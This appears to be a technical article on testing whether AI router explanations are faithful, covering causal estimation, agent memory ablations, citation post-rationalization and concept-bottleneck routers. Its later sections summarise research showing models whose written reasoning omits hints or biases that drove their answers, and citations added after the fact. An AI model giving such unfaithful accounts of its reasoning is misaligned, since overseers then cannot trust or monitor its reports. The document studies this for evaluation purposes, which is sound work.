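Each approach depends on its own model. As freeCodeCamp explains in a tutorial on experiments with language-model products, weighting alone fails if the propensity model is wrong, and prediction alone fails if the outcome model is wrong. Doubly robust estimation combines them. *Causal Inference with DoWhy*, a tutorial on another library, gives a formula for the difference between two groups. Split into one estimate per agent, it puts the success rate of agent $a$ over all $n$ tasks at

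$$\hat m_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left[\hat p_a(X_i) + \frac{\mathbb{1}[a_i = a]}{\hat e_a(X_i)}\,\bigl(Y_i - \hat p_a(X_i)\bigr)\right].$$

Here $a_i$ is the agent that handled task $i$, and $Y_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$ is 1 if agent $a$ handled the task and 0 otherwise. $X_i$ is the recorded properties of the task, $\hat p_a(X_i)$ is agent $a$'s predicted chance of success, and $\hat e_a(X_i)$ is the propensity, the estimated probability that the task goes to agent $a$. The formula starts from the prediction for every task and corrects it with the prediction errors on the tasks agent $a$ handled, weighted by inverse propensity. Agent A's estimated lead is $\hat m_A - \hat m_B$.

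Suppose the outcome model ignores difficulty and predicts 0.80 for agent A and 0.59 for agent B on every task, a difference of 0.21. Agent A did better than predicted on easy tasks and worse on hard ones, and its weighted errors average −0.15 over the 200 tasks. Agent B's weighted errors average +0.135. The estimate is therefore 0.21 − 0.15 − 0.135 = −0.075, which is correct. The table shows agent A's lead, in points, for all four combinations.

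| Outcome model | Propensity model | Estimated lead of agent A |
|---|---|---|
| Uses difficulty | Uses difficulty | −7.5 |
| Ignores difficulty | Uses difficulty | −7.5 |
| Uses difficulty | Ignores difficulty | −7.5 |
| Ignores difficulty | Ignores difficulty | +21 |

When both models ignore difficulty, the doubly robust method returns the raw comparison. This is a concern because both models usually draw on the same log, and if that log has no field for difficulty, neither model can use it.

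The method therefore assumes that the log records everything that affected both the routing and the outcome. It also requires overlap, meaning that each agent has some chance of getting each kind of task. *Uplift Modeling and Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* points out that without overlap, an estimate rests on extrapolation instead of direct comparison. If a router always sends hard tasks to agent B, the log has no evidence of how agent A would do on them. The method further assumes that one assignment doesn't change the result of another. That assumption could fail if extra tasks lengthen an agent's queue and make it miss deadlines.

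Agreement between methods can't verify the first of these assumptions. In the DoWhy tutorial's example on workers' earnings, the unadjusted difference is $1,794 and five adjusted estimates lie between $1,559 and $1,736. Their agreement is reassuring about the choice of formula, but if all five adjust for the same recorded properties, they would all miss the same unrecorded one.

Unlike most people who study past data, router developers control the assignment. A router could choose at random for each task, with a 90% chance of picking the agent it ranks higher and a 10% chance of picking the other, and log the probability each time. The developers would then know the propensities exactly, and every kind of task would have overlap. An edge estimated from that log could justify a claim about $do(A)$, but a tenth of the tasks would go to the lower-ranked agent.

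### How often extracted links are right

Language models can do well on tests of general causal knowledge. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 chose the right causal direction for 97% of pairs of variables in a standard test. Newer models may do better, but the test is easier than judging a link in a routing log. In the test, the model only has to choose which of two variables affects the other. A link in a log concerns one event on one day, and the model has to decide whether there was any causal connection at all. Knowing that server restarts can end time-outs isn't enough to tell whether the restart or agent B's repair ended these.

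Some published accuracy scores don't measure truth. *REMI* (Raman, R and Ragav, 2025) describes an assistant that gives lifestyle advice from a graph of the user's habits. The graph's edges come from the user, from learning, or from a language model that proposes missing links. The graph might give "late bedtime → fatigue next day" a weight of 0.8 because the user often reports the two together. The assistant follows links up to three steps from the problem, and a language model scores the resulting paths for plausibility.

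Raman and colleagues evaluate the result with a measure called Causal Reasoning Accuracy:

$$\text{CRA} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{sim}(f, R) \ge \tau\right],$$

where $F$ is the set of causal factors that the system inferred, $R$ its final answer and $\tau$ a similarity threshold. The measure counts how many inferred factors reappear in the answer. A system that inferred five false causes and repeated all five would score 1.0. REMI scored between 0.4 and 0.8, and a version with memory but no causal reasoning scored 0.0. These figures show that REMI's answers mention its causal graph, which was one of the design goals, but not that the graph is right.

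One of REMI's examples gives reason to doubt the causal links it extracts. A user complains of afternoon tiredness, and the system extracts a link from feeling tired after staying up late to energy dips that happen "even if I sleep decently". The second note is, if anything, evidence that sleep isn't the whole cause. REMI also checks its plans by removing a supposed cause from the graph and seeing whether the path to the problem disappears. A false link would pass this check just as easily, because the check relies on a graph that already contains the link.

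Algorithms that search data for causal structure have different limits. YeckehZaare's *Causal Discovery Produces Hypotheses Under Assumptions* lists hidden confounders, how the data were sampled, and equivalence classes, which are sets of graphs that fit the same data equally well. For example, the chains A → B → C and C → B → A both imply that A and C are related, and that the relation vanishes once B is known. No amount of data can distinguish them without time stamps, an experiment or some further assumption. Task logs usually have time stamps, which rule out many backward arrows but not a shared cause.

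Small samples add further errors. AgentDB's earlier README describes a nightly process that discovers causal patterns, and its example requires three attempts and a success rate of 0.6. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 50% chance of meeting that rate in three attempts, by succeeding at least twice. The example also sets a minimum confidence of 0.7, which may filter out many of these patterns, depending on how the process computes confidence.

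False edges matter even in a system that never shows them to anyone. *CaSKG*, a method for retrieving an agent's stored skills through a graph, calibrates the confidence of its edges on the premise that graph search recovers useful context only when the edges are reliable.

### Causes in the world and causes of the decision

Even if an edge such as "Agent B's repair stopped the time-outs" is true of the servers, it may not have influenced where the router sent the new task. KubeDojo makes the same distinction for SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among its inputs. SHAP describes how a model uses a feature, but doesn't establish that changing the feature in the world would change the outcome.

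A false edge learned from the confounded log can determine a routing decision. For example, a router stores "choosing agent A raises success by 0.21" and uses that edge to pick agent A for a hard task. Without the edge, it would have picked agent B. An explanation that cites the edge is faithful because the edge determined the choice, but the edge's claim is false, and the task is now less likely to succeed. The explanation would still show an operator which record to fix.

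Conversely, an explanation can be unfaithful even when the edge it cites is true and the assignment is sensible. For example, a randomised trial shows that agent B solves more hard tasks, and an engineer stores the result with a cautious confidence of 0.45. The router ignores edges below 0.5, so it doesn't use this one. It sends the next hard task to agent B because agent A is offline, but a separate program then prints the trial as the reason.

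The claim that agent B causes success and the claim that an edge caused a routing decision are about different interventions. Testing the first requires changing which agent handles the tasks and observing the outcomes. For the second, an engineer can change only the edge and rerun the router. The second is usually much easier to test, because an engineer can run a saved router twice on the same task but can't replay past events with a different agent.

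Halpern and Pearl's account of actual causation makes the claim about the decision precise. It represents a system by equations that compute each variable from others. For a router, the program itself supplies the equations. Let $E = 1$ mean that a particular edge was in the store, and let $D = B$ mean that the router chose agent B. On the version that Halpern published in 2015, $E = 1$ is an actual cause of $D = B$ if both were the case, and if there is some set of other variables $W$, possibly empty, such that

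$$E \leftarrow 0,\quad W \leftarrow w^{*} \quad\text{gives}\quad D \neq B,$$

where $w^*$ are the values those variables really had. A general definition also requires that the cause contain nothing superfluous, but a single edge meets that condition automatically.

Holding $W$ fixed matters when a router has a backup. Suppose a router assigns a task to agent B if a qualifying edge recommends that agent, and a fallback rule also picks agent B whenever no edge qualifies. If an engineer deletes the edge and reruns the task, the fallback fires and the router still chooses agent B. But if the engineer also stops the fallback from firing, because it didn't fire in the original run, the router no longer chooses agent B. So the edge was an actual cause of the choice, even though the router would have chosen agent B without it.

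An operator can keep the fallback from running to find out what produced the assignment, or let it run to predict whether removing a bad edge will change future assignments. If more edges supported the choice than were needed, removing one won't change it, so the operator has to remove several together.

Some systems record the causes of a decision directly. agentfootprint's *Causal memory deep-dive* gives the example of a loan application with a credit score of 580 and a threshold of 600. The system saves the rule it evaluated, both numbers, and the result, so an agent can answer a question about the refusal days later without reconstructing the decision. Oz's *Causal Edges* documents a "CAUSED_BY" edge from a derived fact to the observation a program computed it from. Edges like these can be highly reliable because the program that computes the result also writes the edge.

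Stored causal links don't support claims about the world beyond the decision. The saved loan record can establish that a score of 580 failed the test, but not that applicants with such scores are less likely to repay. Even as an account of the decision, some parts of the record are harder to check than others. Along with the rule and its values, agentfootprint's example saves a written "rationale" for choosing "credit too low" as the stated reason. An engineer can check the comparison of 580 with 600 by running it again, but the rationale is a further explanation that needs its own test.

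## When a language model reads the patterns and then decides

When a router puts the retrieved cases into a prompt and lets a language model choose the agent, an engineer cannot check the choice by recounting votes or rerunning a formula with different weights. A log can show which cases were in the prompt, but not whether the model used them.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, separates four conditions: the system kept the record (preservation), the record reached the prompt (access), the model incorporated it into its reasoning (utilization), and the result improved (behavioural effect). An explanation that cites retrieved patterns usually documents access and leaves the reader to infer utilization, which can be a mistake. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed four earlier memory benchmarks and found that in 5.8–13.7% of samples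 the answer was wrong although the retrieved text contained enough evidence for the right one.

The studies in this section used household simulations, web tasks and question answering. None tested a router, so their percentages apply to routing only by analogy. Their methods are easier to transfer, because a router's prompt can be altered in the same ways.

### Altering the experience an agent receives

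*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that reuse records of earlier tasks while the underlying language model stays unchanged. It defines experience faithfulness as how much an agent's behaviour causally depends on the experience in its input. An agent counts as using the experience faithfully if altering it significantly changes the agent's behaviour. An agent can meet this test without explaining itself, but an explanation that cites the experience as the reason for a choice can be faithful only if the choice depended on that experience.

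They write the agent's output as

$$y = \pi_\theta\big([x;\, M^{\text{raw}}(x);\, M^{\text{cond}}(x)]\big),$$

where $x$ is the task, $\pi_\theta$ is the language model, and the square brackets mean that everything goes into one prompt. $M^{\text{raw}}(x)$ is raw experience, the step-by-step records of similar tasks that succeeded. $M^{\text{cond}}(x)$ is condensed experience, short lessons drawn from both successes and failures. For the login complaint, raw experience would include the commands agent B ran and the server's replies. Condensed experience might be the single line "for time-outs, check the session store first".

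Zhao and colleagues removed each kind of experience altogether, and also altered it in five ways:

| Alteration | Applied to | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Both | Deletes the content but keeps the line that introduces it |
| Irrelevant | Both | Substitutes material unrelated to the task |
| Shuffle | Raw | Puts the steps in random order |
| Corrupt | Condensed | Damages key parts of the lesson |
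| Filler | Condensed | Replaces the lesson with symbols such as "\*\*\*" |

They applied these to four published designs for agents with memory, using 13 language models and nine benchmarks:

- ExpeL gathers its experience in advance and supplies both lessons and similar successful records.
- Dynamic Cheatsheet updates its memory after every task and retrieves the three most similar past inputs with their outputs.
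- ReasoningBank also updates as it goes, but stores only lessons of a few sentences each.
- G-Memory keeps a shared memory for a team of agents, with lessons, curated records and records of the team's own runs.

The table shows some of G-Memory's results on ALFWorld, a benchmark of 134 household chores simulated in text, such as cleaning an apple and putting it in the fridge.

| Language model | Alteration | Tasks completed |
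|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | None | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | Curated records replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | Records of the team's own runs emptied | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Lessons replaced with filler | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Records of the team's own runs shuffled | 47.0% |

Replacing the lessons with meaningless symbols cost the team a net total of one task. ExpeL showed the same contrast. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 it answered 53% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The score stayed between 47% and 56% however Zhao and colleagues altered the lessons, while altering the raw records caused larger swings. (They used only 100 questions, so a difference of a few points could be chance.)

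The lessons might have had little effect because the raw records already contained the same information. ReasoningBank's agents receive only lessons, so they offer a way to check this. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of jobs on simulated websites. But corrupted lessons, irrelevant lessons and filler did about as well as the real ones, and sometimes slightly better. The lessons' content made similarly little difference with three other models.

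Removing the lessons made the agents worse, but most of the benefit seems to have come from having some text in that position, perhaps because of its format. A leave-one-out test on a prompt can therefore overstate how much the removed content mattered. An engineer who removes a cited case and sees the router's choice change should also try replacing the case with an unrelated one of similar length.

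Zhao and colleagues compared six Qwen3 models of between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters in ExpeL, where each model writes its own lessons. Altering the lessons had little consistent effect even on the larger models, which completed more tasks and would be expected to write better lessons.

These results suggest that it matters whether a router's store holds case 212 in full or as a summary. If the store has merged the case with similar ones into a general lesson, the model may be less likely to act on it, although the explanation can cite it just as confidently.

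### Why lessons had so little effect

Zhao and colleagues propose three causes: the lessons are often poor, language models give them little weight, and some tasks don't need them.

To examine the quality of the lessons, the researchers collected WebArena tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. They sorted the failures into distraction from the goal, reliance on assumptions that didn't fit the current page, and premature conclusions. With Qwen3-32B, distraction accounted for 62–79% of these failures, depending on the group of tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it accounted for 19–45%, and premature conclusions caused half the failures on map tasks.

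In one example, a user asked what refund to expect from an order cancelled in 2022. One lesson was to avoid opening an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent followed it and reported $2,126.32 from the wrong order. Without the lesson, the agent opened the order and reported the correct amount, $365.42.

To examine the second cause, Zhao and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output. The lessons had low scores throughout the network, raw records had moderate ones, and the record of the current task dominated the later layers. This fits the idea that the model favours recent context. But they calculated the scores only for the prompt just before the agent's final action, when a lesson that had guided the first search might no longer matter. They also approximated the scores from the size of the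 gradients, so the scores are themselves an explanation that needs checking.

The third cause is that a language model may already know enough to do the task. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of questions about linked facts, ExpeL with Qwen3-32B got 62 of 100 right with its normal experience and 63 to 65 right under every alteration, including alterations to the raw records. Routing could easily be a task of this kind. A model that sees a complaint about access rights and an agent named "security" probably needs no past cases to match them. If so, the cases it cites would have had no effect on its choice.

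### What a success rate can hide

Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness by changes in behaviour, but they measure it mostly by changes in success rates. Behaviour can change while the success rate stays the same. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks, and replacing its lessons makes it fail ten of those and complete ten others. The success rate is still 60%, although the lessons affected the outcome of 20 tasks. An agent might also complete the same task by a different route, which the success rate wouldn't show.

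The refund example suggests that some cancelling of this kind took place, because the agent followed a lesson to a wrong answer. If bad lessons cause about as many failures as good ones prevent, scrambling them all would leave the average unchanged. The study's evidence that agents misuse lessons therefore weakens its evidence that they ignore them.

The alterations also vary in strength. In the published example of a corrupted lesson, error codes replace a few words but most of the advice is still readable, so an agent that behaved the same afterwards may still have read it. Irrelevant records could mislead an agent, so a large fall in success shows only that the agent was sensitive to text in that position, not that the original record had guided it. Emptying or removing the record avoids this problem, and those alterations also lowered success on most tasks other than question answering.

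Short memories can change a model's answers when they suggest a particular answer. Xiang and colleagues asked language models factual questions with and without a natural-sounding user memory that suggested a wrong answer, for example that the user's school taught that the Great Wall is visible from space. The memory lowered the accuracy of all three models they tested. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell the most, from 56.1% to 40.2%, while its rate of agreement with the user's mistaken belief rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

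The difference is probably due to how specific the text is. A model can copy an answer from a remembered claim, but advice to refine a search gives it little to act on. A stored pattern such as "agent B resolved the login time-outs" names an agent, so it may influence a router more than the lessons in Zhao and colleagues' study influenced their agents. If so, the greater danger would be that an irrelevant or false pattern determines the assignment, as the false edge from the confounded log did.

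### Replaying one decision with and without a memory

An engineer can avoid the trouble with success rates by looking at a single decision. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, do this in a system called Anchor, which uses locally verified memory, meaning that it tests each memory on the decision the memory came from before storing it. The procedure is as follows:

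1. The agent finishes a task, and a language model picks up to five steps that mattered.
2. The language model writes a short memory about each step and labels the original action as one to repeat or one to correct.
3. Anchor reloads the exact prompt the agent had at that step and calculates the probability of each available action.
4. It adds the memory to the prompt, changes nothing else, and calculates the probabilities again.
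5. It stores the memory if the probabilities moved far enough and in the right direction.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to look at an alarm clock under a desk lamp. It began in the middle of the room and correctly went to the desk. Anchor tested two memories on this first decision. One described going to the desk as the action that reaches the target objects, and the other said that the agent had already gone there and should check that the clock was in view. Both concern the same desk and the same clock, and an embedding might well place them close together. Their effects were opposite:

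| | Probability of "go to" | Probability of "look" | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added memory | 0.835 | about 0.165 | – |
| Going to the desk reaches the objects | 0.995 | about 0.005 | 0.074 bits |
| The agent has already reached the desk | 0.148 | 0.852 | 0.375 bits |

The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities without and with the memory, and $\bar P$ is their average, then

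$$M = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, \bar P) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, \bar P), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, \bar P) = \sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{\bar P(a)}.$$

The shift, $M$, is 0 bits when the two sets are identical and 1 bit when they have no action in common. Yin and colleagues use the fact that no action's probability can change by more than $\sqrt{2 \ln 2 \cdot M}$. For instance, a memory with a shift of 0.001 bits can change an action's probability by at most about 4 percentage points.

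Most of the 2,785 memories tested in ALFWorld had a shift close to zero, even though a language model had written each one specifically about the decision in question. This supports the view that much of what an agent stores barely affects its choices. But the ALFWorld test compares only the first token (a word or part of one) of each action, which is usually the verb, so a memory that redirected the agent from one desk to another would appear to have no effect.

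The size of a shift was a poor guide to whether a memory helps. With no memory, an agent using Qwen3.5-27B completed 61.2% of new ALFWorld tasks. Storing every memory raised this to 73.4%, and dropping those with small shifts raised it only to 74.9%. When Anchor also checked the direction of the shift, the agent completed 96.3% of the tasks, with 41% fewer memories than when Anchor stored everything. An explanation also needs to give the direction, because a case in a prompt can lower the probability of the agent that the model chose, just as the most similar case in the vote on suspended users supported the losing agent.

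A shift at the original decision doesn't prove that the memory influenced a later one. Yin and colleagues describe a later task in which Anchor retrieved a memory about cleaning objects before storing them, and the agent then cleaned an apple. They report only that the action followed the retrieval and matched the memory. The agent might have cleaned the apple anyway, and showing that it wouldn't have would require a second replay at that step.

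This method suits routing because the options are a short, fixed list of agents. An engineer needs the saved prompt and three versions of it. The invented figures below show the probability that each of three routers chooses agent B.

| Router | With case 212 | Case 212 removed | Unrelated case in its place | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 | Case 212 had little effect |
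| Y | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.46 | The content of case 212 favoured agent B |
| Z | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.79 | Any case in that position would have done |

In another version, the engineer could change case 212 only by crediting the repair to agent C. If the probability moves to agent C, the model was responding to who solved the earlier problem and not just to the subject. The engineer has to score each agent's whole name, because "agent B" and "agent C" start with the same token. Some commercial models don't provide their probabilities, but the engineer can estimate them to within roughly ten percentage points by running each version about a hundred times and counting the choices.

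### Citations attached after the answer

A router that names case 212 as its reason is much like a question-answering system that cites a document, and researchers have studied such systems in more detail. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the document. A model may instead answer from what it learned in training and then cite a document that agrees, which they call post-rationalization. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

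A more recent paper, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026), reports a lower figure. It added a control to an existing method and found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 57%, which is a maximum and comes from a different test.

Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether training a model to answer correctly makes its citations more honest. They compared a standard model with three search agents trained from it using other developers' reinforcement learning methods, which rewarded correct answers. The agents post-rationalized about as often as the original model, and one was slightly worse. A company that trained its router only on whether assignments succeeded would have no reason to expect more honest citations, since the reward doesn't depend on which case the router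 cites.

Testing a citation by removing its source resembles leave-one-out for votes. Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed a more economical version, ContextCite, in 2024. It removes random selections of sentences or documents from the prompt, measures how likely the model is to produce its original answer each time, and fits a simple formula to the results:

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1 - p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i.$$

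Here $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ stayed in the prompt and 0 if not, and $p(v)$ is the probability of the original answer. The weight $w_i$ estimates how much source $i$ supported that answer. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, so a few dozen removals can be enough for a long prompt.

The formula adds up separate effects, so its weights can't show that either of two cases would have been enough on its own. Removing sources also reveals little when the model could already answer without them. The answer stays the same after every removal, so the weights stay small. This correctly reflects the sources' small effect but doesn't identify what produced the answer.

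Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that removal requires or to train models with it. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the model's attention weights to predict the effect of removing a source, after learning from actual removals how much to rely on each part of the attention mechanism. *SelfCite* (2025) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency as training goals by rewarding a model for citing text whose removal makes the answer less likely and which is enough to support the answer alone. A similar reward could teach a router to cite cases that affected its choice.

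*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone can't establish citation faithfulness, and that researchers have to look inside the model. It traces citing to a set of components spread over several stages of the network, and reports that intervening on them can correct some failures, such as a missing citation. The argument is persuasive when the model both remembers a fact and reads it in a document, because removing the document won't change the answer, whichever one it relied on. But if removing the document does change the answer, and putting an unrelated document in its place doesn't restore it, that is good evidence that the answer depended on the original document. This test doesn't require access to the model's internals, which most companies that buy a language model from someone else don't have.

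### Reasoning written before the choice

A language model can also write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it names an agent. This looks more trustworthy than a citation added afterwards, because the model reads the reasoning while choosing. But a model can favour an answer before it writes anything, and the chain of thought can leave out what caused that preference.

Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples, and in one version arranged the examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions. Across 13 types of task, biases like this one lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave other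 grounds for the biased answer. Similarly, a router whose prompt always listed the same agent first could wrongly favor that agent and then cite the agent's skills as the reason.

Anthropic applied the same idea in 2025 to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. Yanda Chen and colleagues added a hint to each question, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarises the study's range as 1–20%, which fits many of the individual settings better than it fits the averages.

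The same paper collects newer results, which vary widely. Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download) and found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%. Training method mattered more than model size. In another experiment, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10–14 points without lowering accuracy. A third group damaged individual reasoning steps and found that steps beyond about 70–85% of the way through no longer affected the answer, so a model may keep generating reasoning after its answer is fixed. None of these figures is for the strongest models of autumn 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations old, and Young's sample leaves out the leading closed models.

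The hint studies also measure only how often a text omits one influence that the researchers planted, and the rest of the text may still be accurate. The results depend on the judge, usually another language model, that decides whether a passage acknowledges the hint. A stricter judge will report a lower rate of acknowledgment.

There is a good argument that written reasoning is informative despite these omissions. A model can use a hint that names the answer without writing anything down, but it may need to write out the steps of a hard calculation, using the text as working memory. Sydney Von Arx, Amy Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this case in 2025. When they changed the hints so that using them required substantial reasoning, the text nearly always showed that the models had used them. This is encouraging for anyone monitoring models for complicated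 misbehaviour.

By that argument, explanations of routing decisions usually deserve less trust. A model can match a login problem to an agent with "login" in its description without writing out any steps, so nothing forces it to state the real basis of the choice. Weighing price, queue length and past results for eight agents might require written steps, and an engineer could reasonably trust that reasoning more. In either case, the engineer can use the text to decide what to test. If the model wrote that agent A was too expensive, the engineer can lower agent A's price in the saved prompt and run the choice again.

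The hint test detects influences that an explanation leaves out. For routers, it should also detect cited cases that had no influence, since an explanation based on retrieved patterns is at least as likely to make that error. Suppose an engineer runs 200 tasks with and without their closest case, and the case changes the choice in 40 of them. To measure omission, as in Anthropic's study, the engineer checks how often the rationale mentions the case in those 40. In the other 160, the engineer counts how often the rationale cites the case even though it didn't change the choice. If it does so in 150, most of its citations are to cases that made no difference on their own, although a few may have mattered in combination with others.

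## Routers built so that the explanation is the computation

Some developers avoid relying on a language model's rationale by restricting what the router can use. This approach is consistent with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's general argument for readable models in high-stakes decisions. One such design, the concept bottleneck, bases the decision only on a short list of named properties of the input. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced it in 2020, and researchers have mostly applied it to images. An explanation that shows the whole list includes everything the final step used.

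Štorek and colleagues built a concept bottleneck for choosing among language models. Their router, Routesplain, handles software questions in two stages:

1. A first network, $h$, turns the query's embedding into scores for named concepts. These cover the task, the programming language, the natural language, the subject area, the code libraries involved and three measures of complexity.
2. A second network, $g$, receives only those scores and predicts how likely each model is to answer correctly. The router picks the model with the highest prediction.

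The whole router is therefore

$$f(x) = g(h(x)),$$

where $x$ is the embedding. The explanation consists of the concept scores that $g$ received, so no language model has to write one. If Routesplain mistakes a PHP question for a Python one, a user can correct that concept and run $g$ again without retraining anything.

To train and test the router, Štorek and colleagues ran 16 models on 38,685 examples from eight tasks, including writing code, repairing it, predicting a program's output and answering computer science questions. The models' strengths differed enough from concept to concept to make the design plausible. For example, the Llama models solved more than 93% of the PHP problems, while OpenAI's o-series models did well on Rust and Swift.

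### The price of using only named concepts

The most informative comparison is with a network that chooses a model directly from the same embedding. When cost didn't matter, this direct network picked a model that answered correctly 63.46% of the time and Routesplain 62.27%, so the bottleneck lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points. Across 20 weights on cost, the direct network was significantly more accurate at three and Routesplain at one. The paper's claim to equal or beat the alternatives is therefore fair for most weights but not for the one with the highest accuracy. Routesplain beat the other two learned routers, and with a small weight on cost it was 8.52 points more accurate than GPT-4.1 alone, at 39% lower cost.

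The researchers ran two further experiments to see which concepts mattered. In one, they removed a group of concepts and retrained the router. In the other, they kept the router but replaced its predictions for one group with the true labels. The table gives the accuracy when cost didn't matter.

| Concept group | Retrained without it | True labels supplied |
|---|---|---|
| None changed | 62.27% | 62.27% |
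| Task | 62.27% | 62.30% |
| Subject area | 62.19% | 62.27% |
| Libraries | 61.69% | 62.26% |
| Natural language | 62.11% | 62.26% |
| Programming language | 60.43% | 62.27% |
| Complexity | 61.45% | 66.32% |

The router did just as well without the task concepts, probably because the task can usually be inferred from the other concepts. A rationale that listed "task: code completion" would accurately report what $g$ received but could easily mislead a reader about what made a difference. Printing every concept gives a complete list but doesn't show which ones mattered. To find that out, an engineer has to edit a concept and rerun $g$.

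Štorek and colleagues did this for programming languages. They made up 1,000 lists of concepts for each of five pairs of languages, such as PHP and Rust, and ran each list twice, changing only the language. The switch raised the probability of choosing one of the three best models for the new language by 37 percentage points. So $g$ responds to the language in a sensible direction. But the lists went directly into $g$, so the experiment doesn't test whether $h$ detects the language of a real question.

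The second stage is a neural network with 176 hidden units, so a user can see that changing PHP to Rust changes which model is selected, but can't read a rule for that change from the network.

### What "complexity" stands for

Supplying the true complexity labels raised accuracy by 4.05 points, far more than any other group did. In Routesplain, "complexity: 0.75" means that 75% of the models are expected to fail, though a reader would probably take it to mean long or intricate code. There are separate scores for the reasoning models, the remaining models, and all 16 together. The researchers also tried conventional measures such as the number of lines of code, but these didn't improve the routing of code-generation tasks.

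The 4.05-point gain is therefore more an upper limit than an estimate of the gain in practice. The true labels come from the same results that the router is meant to predict, so they are not available for a new question. If the true failure rate among reasoning models is 0, for example, every one of them answered correctly, and picking any of them is certain to succeed.

This definition also moves much of the routing decision into the first stage. Suppose $h$ predicts that 20% of the reasoning models and 70% of the others will fail. That prediction largely settles which kind of model to use before $g$ runs, and $h$ makes it from an embedding that nobody can read. The rationale reports the result as "reasoning complexity: 0.2", which is faithful to what $g$ received. But an operator who wants to know why a reasoning model got the task needs to know why $h$ predicted that so many of the others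 would fail, and Routesplain does not explain that.

The complexity of the same text can also change when the pool of models changes. If 12 of 16 models fail a question, its complexity is 0.75. Adding four stronger models that all succeed lowers it to 0.60. "Predicted share of models that will fail" would be a clearer label, and the rationale could include the average error of these predictions, which is 0.18, or nearly three models in 16.

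### Scores that carry more than their names suggest

A concept score can also contain information that its name doesn't suggest, which researchers call concept leakage. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 with a network that had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. It used two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. For all other digits the right answer to both questions is no, so the concepts should be useless. The network still did better than chance on them because the scores weren't exactly zero. Small differences between, say, 0.02 and 0.06 reflected the shape of the digit, and the second stage had learned to use them.

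Routesplain's training guards against part of this. Štorek and colleagues trained the two networks separately and gave $g$ the true labels, which for a programming language are exactly 0 or 1, so $g$ could not learn a code hidden in the decimals. But in use, $g$ receives the decimals that $h$ produces. A question that scores 0.55 for Python and 0.40 for Julia might go to a different model from one that scores 0.98 for Python, but a rationale that printed only the top language would be the same for both.

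The paper reports no test for leakage. A simple test would be to round all the yes-or-no concepts to 0 or 1, rerun the test questions and count how many choices change. The complexity scores can't be rounded this way, and they can carry the most extra information.

A router can also predict a concept correctly for the wrong reason. Routesplain's code-repair questions all use a fixed wording, including a statement that the code doesn't work, so $h$ might recognise the wording instead of the need for a repair. Its nearly perfect scores on the task concepts could result from either. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Without Embeddings*, warn that routers can use such templates to identify the benchmark a question came from and pick whichever model did well on it. They removed the templates before testing their own router, a sensible precaution for anyone who wants to claim that a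 concept represents what its name describes.

### Abilities, difficulty and named features

IRT-Router, which Wei Song and colleagues introduced in 2025, borrows its explanation from educational testing. Item response theory predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly from the student's ability and the question's difficulty. In its simplest form,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}},$$

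where $\theta$ is the ability, $b$ the difficulty and $a$ how sharply success depends on the gap between them. For a question with $a = 2$ and $b = 0.7$, a model with an ability of 1.2 has a 73% chance of success and one with an ability of 0.5 has a 40% chance. These numbers are the rule's own working, so an explanation that prints them doesn't need a separate account.

With a single ability per model, though, the stronger model has the better chance on every question. The router could then decide only whether a question is hard enough to justify the stronger model's price. Specialisation requires several abilities per model, as in IRT-Router, and the abilities learned in training have no names. A new question also has no record of right and wrong answers, so the router must estimate its difficulty from a neural embedding. "Difficulty" therefore has the same weakness as Routesplain's "complexity",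 because the step that produces it is unclear even though the formula that uses it is clear.

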